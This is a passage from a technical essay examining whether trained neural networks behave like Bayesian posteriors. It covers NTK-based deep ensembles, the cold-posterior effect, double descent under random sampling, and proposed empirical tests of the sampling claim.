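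A Bayesian can reply that −‖f‖²/2 acts as a log prior density, so the two derivations express the same preference in different terms. The Bayesian derivation also identifies λ with the noise variance and provides the marginal likelihood for comparing kernels. It guarantees that if the true function is drawn from the prior, no other prediction has a lower expected squared error.

These are good reasons to use the Bayesian description, but they don't explain why a Gaussian process predicts well on photographs, which are not known to come from its prior. Simon and colleagues derived a formula for test error that holds the target fixed and averages only over training sets. It gives the same error whether or not we call the method Bayesian. The success of Gaussian processes is therefore evidence that the kernel suits the data, and a network could share that advantage without having a posterior.

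### Why an ensemble of wide networks is not a posterior

Very wide networks share the mean formula of a Gaussian process even when gradient descent trains all their layers. Lee, Xiao and colleagues also found that the spread of such networks around the mean, from one random start to another, generally does not correspond to the posterior of any probabilistic model.

The earlier example shows the mismatch. It has a network with one hidden layer, two inputs 60 degrees apart, and a training output of 1 at the first input x. After training, the output at the second input x' is f₀(x') + 0.47 × (1 − f₀(x)), where f₀ is the initial random function. The two initial outputs each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.61, so the variance at x' after training is 1 + 0.47² − 2 × 0.47 × 0.61, or about 0.65.

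| Method | Mean at x' | Variance at x' | Chance of a positive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian conditioning with the NNGP kernel | 0.61 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Gradient descent on all layers from random starts | 0.47 | 0.65 | 72% |
| Bayesian conditioning with the NTK as the kernel | 0.47 | 1.56 | 65% |

The trained networks match the NTK posterior in mean but not in variance. Part of the difference is scale, because the NTK has a prior variance of 2 in this example and the random network has 1. However, no single rescaling of the NTK removes the whole difference. Multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the variance by that constant and leaves the noise-free mean unchanged, but the constant needed to match the variance is 0.42 for two inputs at 60 degrees and 0.47 for two at right angles.

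He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the mismatch to the hidden layers. Training uses the whole NTK, including the hidden layers' contribution, but the initial outputs vary only according to the NNGP kernel. The mismatch disappears if we train only the output layer, because training then uses the NNGP kernel too. The other exception that Lee, Xiao and colleagues mention is a linear network without biases, for which the two kernels are proportional.

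He and colleagues also found a way to train all the layers and still get a posterior, by supplying the missing variance:

1. Draw a random network as usual.
2. Draw a second set of random weights and set those of its output layer to zero. Multiply each of the others by the derivative of the first network's output with respect to the corresponding weight, and add up the products. The result is another random function of the input.
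3. Add this function to the network's output and keep it fixed while training the network.

In the infinite-width limit, the sum starts as a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel is the NTK, and training turns it into a sample from the matching posterior. This adds negligible computation. He et al. proved that, in this limit, the modified ensembles make more cautious predictions than ordinary ones. In experiments with finite networks, they could also outperform ordinary ensembles on inputs unlike the training data.

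However, the correction doesn't change the mean, so an infinitely large ordinary ensemble and an infinitely large corrected one make the same average prediction, although only the second is Bayesian. We therefore cannot use their accuracy on a regression task to tell whether the uncertainty claim is true. The sampling claim is more defensible because it can be approximately true. In the example, 72 per cent of trained networks would give the second input a positive label, compared with 78 per cent of draws from the NNGP posterior.

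### Sharper posteriors that predict better

If averaging over the posterior explained why networks generalise, networks averaged this way should predict at least as well as ordinary ones. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that they predicted worse. They added enough noise to gradient descent that it visited weight settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, then averaged the predictions of networks saved along the way.

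For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the average of these posterior samples reached 88.2 per cent accuracy, while a single network trained by SGD reached 92.2 per cent. The average improved when Wenzel and colleagues sharpened the posterior by raising its density to the power 1/T, with temperature T below 1. At T = 0.0001, the average outperformed the single SGD network. On film reviews, the true posterior gave 81.95 per cent accuracy, and the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

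A posterior with T below 1 is called a cold posterior. Setting T to 1/10 is like counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. No prior belief justifies counting the same evidence ten times, so the improvement suggests that something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

Wenzel and colleagues found little wrong with the sampling. When they generated data from small random networks, so that the prior was correct by construction, T = 1 predicted best, and a more exact sampler gave matching results. Neither changing the batch size nor extrapolating to an infinite number of samples removed the effect on real data. They suspected the prior, because a residual network drawn at random from it typically assigned nearly all the training pictures to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not fix the problem.

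Part of the effect may come from training tricks that distort the likelihood. Without data augmentation and batch normalisation, the residual network reached 87.1 per cent accuracy at T = 1 and 87.8 per cent at the best cold temperature, with about the same cross-entropy. But cooling also helped the film-review network, which used neither trick.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors greatly overestimate the label noise in datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two people labelling the same picture would almost always agree, and a colder posterior can reflect this better. They show that in Gaussian process regression, any positive temperature gives a valid posterior under a modified prior. Multiplying both the kernel and the noise variance by the temperature T multiplies the posterior variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged.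 Classification has no such exact equivalence.

Laurence Aitchison's explanation is based on how people build datasets. Suppose the curators keep a picture only if three people independently give it the same label. If a model gives that label probability p, the probability that all three people choose it is p³, so one recorded label carries the evidence of three. Raising the likelihood to a power is then the correct Bayesian treatment.

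Pavel Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation. In 2021 they used a sampler that needed much more computation and found little sign of the effect without augmentation. Separate runs of their sampler agreed closely on about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but not on all the weights. Agreement on predictions does not guarantee that the sampler visited each region of parameter space in proportion to its volume, so their finding is not conclusive. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation does not explain it in every model.

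Cooling can also correct an error in an approximate posterior. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, and a prediction depends on their sum. The true variance of the sum is 0.2. A mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent, gives each a variance of 0.19 and their sum a variance of 0.38. Cooling to T = 0.53 reduces this to the correct 0.2. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that a suitable cold temperature can recover the exact Bayesian prediction. This cannot explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who did not use a mean-field approximation, but it may explain some other reports of the effect.

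The debate was still open in 2026. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explores whether a better prior could make cooling unnecessary. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors did better in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The tests used simplified Atari games, with 50 runs at each temperature. The paper also cites a proof that tempering makes no difference to prediction under certain conditions, including a large sample. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) studies how tempering affects prediction in linear networks.

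The cold posterior results count mainly against the claims about averaging and uncertainty, at least with the standard priors, and weaken the Oxford group's argument less. The average of posterior samples at T = 1 still achieved 95 per cent of SGD's improvement over chance on CIFAR-10, although it made 1.5 times as many errors. A prior can be far better than a flat one without being the best available. Skalse also pointed out in the online discussion that even if SGD is roughly Bayesian, exact Bayesian inference might not generalise better, because SGD may add a useful bias of its own. The posteriors also differ, since Mingard and colleagues require zero training errors, which they liken to a low-temperature version of the cross-entropy loss.

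### Would random sampling show double descent?

In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that SGD could not have exactly the same outcomes as random sampling, because random sampling would not show double descent. He did not think this contradicted the claim that most of the bias comes from the architecture and initialisation, and Skalse broadly agreed with him.

The linear model with imprecise thermometers, with d features and 100 training examples, provides a simple test. We give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/d², which is about the right size for the true weights. The targets also contain noise that the features cannot predict, with a variance of about 1/d. The table compares the posterior mean's test error when we assume almost no noise with its error when we assume the realistic amount.

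| Features | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no assumed noise | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Realistic assumed noise | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

With almost no assumed noise, the posterior mean is the least-squares fit below 100 features and the smallest-norm exact fit above, so it has the same double descent as the original model. Drawing one set of weights at random from the posterior, as guess-and-check would, adds an error of about (d − 100)/d² above 100 features. This added error never exceeds 0.0025, so random sampling also shows the peak and the second descent. With realistic noise, the peak disappears.

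Shah's remark is therefore not true in general. Double descent in this model comes from fitting noisy targets exactly, and it also occurs when a random sampler fits them exactly. The evidence for neural networks is less direct, because Wilson and Izmailov removed the peak by averaging over many solutions that came from training rather than random sampling. Even so, double descent in trained networks does not show that training differs from random sampling.

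### The match depends on the initial weights

Skalse grants that the sampling claim fails if every weight starts at zero. In a ReLU network, all the hidden units then output zero, so the gradient for their outgoing weights is zero. The gradient for the incoming weights is also zero, because the outgoing weights are zero. Only the output bias can change, so the network can learn only a constant function.

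A defender could answer that the initial distribution is meant to be the prior, and that nothing can be learned from a prior concentrated on a single point either. This answer is harder to apply to Peleg and Hein's experiments, because changing the size of the initial weights made SGD much more accurate without changing the prior over classifications. At most one of the two sets of trained networks can be a sample from the posterior.

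The sampling claim is thus about particular combinations of architecture, initial weights and training method. Mingard accepts limits of this kind in a popular account, which says that the group had not extensively tested tanh networks in the chaotic regime, where the optimiser might matter more.

### Whether the word adds anything

A contributor called Zach summarised the work of Mingard and colleagues for an AI alignment newsletter. He took the main point to be that the architecture explains generalisation much better than the details of SGD do, since SGD behaves much like random sampling. He found the description of SGD as almost Bayesian a distraction from this. Shah, who posted the summary with his own comments, agreed about the main point.

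Skalse replied that the main point was that functions that generalise well have large volumes in parameter space, and that SGD finds functions with probability roughly proportional to their volume. Calling SGD Bayesian, he said, was one way of expressing the second claim. Shah could not see how this differed from Zach's version. He compared the label to calling Martin Luther King a criminal, which is literally defensible but suggests something else, though he admitted the comparison was exaggerated. The title had made him expect a very different claim. Skalse conceded that the wording could be mildly misleading and said he had originally wanted more geometric language.

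The label "Bayesian" is easy to stretch, and people have applied it to networks for nearly opposite reasons. *Everything that Works Works Because it's Bayesian* (2017), a blog post that its author describes as a provocative joke, proposes that Bayesians reinterpret each successful method as approximate Bayesian inference and then claim the credit. It attributes deep learning's success to SGD, whose preference for flat regions might be a crude Bayesian Occam's razor, and calls the networks themselves dumb. Three years later, the Oxford group credited the networks' prior instead and denied that SGD was the main source of the bias.

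Any method that fits its training data is also Bayesian in a trivial sense. Suppose a method trained on a set S ends at each function f with probability Q(f), and all these functions fit S. If we take Q as the prior, conditioning on S leaves it unchanged, so Q is also the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues similarly call one of their own proofs vacuous "in a sense" because reweighting the prior can produce any posterior. The sampling claim avoids this triviality only because the Oxford group fixes the prior in advance, as the distribution of functions that random initial weights produce.

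I think Skalse is right that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, but Zach and Shah are right to object to calling this "Bayesian". The volume claim is testable and has good evidence in small systems. It also gives some support to describing networks as Bayesian, since it lets researchers use the marginal likelihood of a random network to predict the behaviour of a trained one. But it doesn't imply averaging or calibrated uncertainty, which many readers will take "Bayesian" to mean.

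### Observations that would tell the two apart

If a network shared more mistakes with its matching Gaussian process than with an equally accurate random forest, that would be evidence that the network and the Gaussian process generalise for the same reason, but not that the reason is Bayesian. Kernel ridge regression has no posterior, yet it would share every mistake with its matching Gaussian process because the two make identical predictions.

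A sharper test of the sampling claim compares how often training reaches each of two functions. When the likelihood is either 0 or 1, conditioning removes functions that do not fit the data and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In the example with three inputs, 000 is 16 times as probable as 010 whether we have observed only the first label or both outer ones. One could train many small networks, count how often they reach each function, and then repeat the training with extra examples that both functions already label correctly. If the sampling claim is true, the ratio of the two counts should stay the same. A method that seeks the largest margin would generally fail this test, because extra examples can change which function has the larger margin. The test does not require a Gaussian process approximation or an estimate of the prior.

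One could test the uncertainty claim by labelling data with random networks, so that the prior is correct by construction. One would then train many new networks, with the same architecture and initial distribution, on some of those labels. If the claim holds, then on held-out inputs where 80 per cent of the trained networks agree, the majority should be right about 80 per cent of the time. Unlike the cold posterior results, a clear failure in this test could not be blamed on a bad prior.

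Another test is whether the order of the data affects the result. A Bayesian posterior does not depend on which half of the data arrives first, but a network trained on one half and then the other often forgets part of what it learned from the first. Even if ordinary training on shuffled data satisfies the sampling claim, training in sequence may not.
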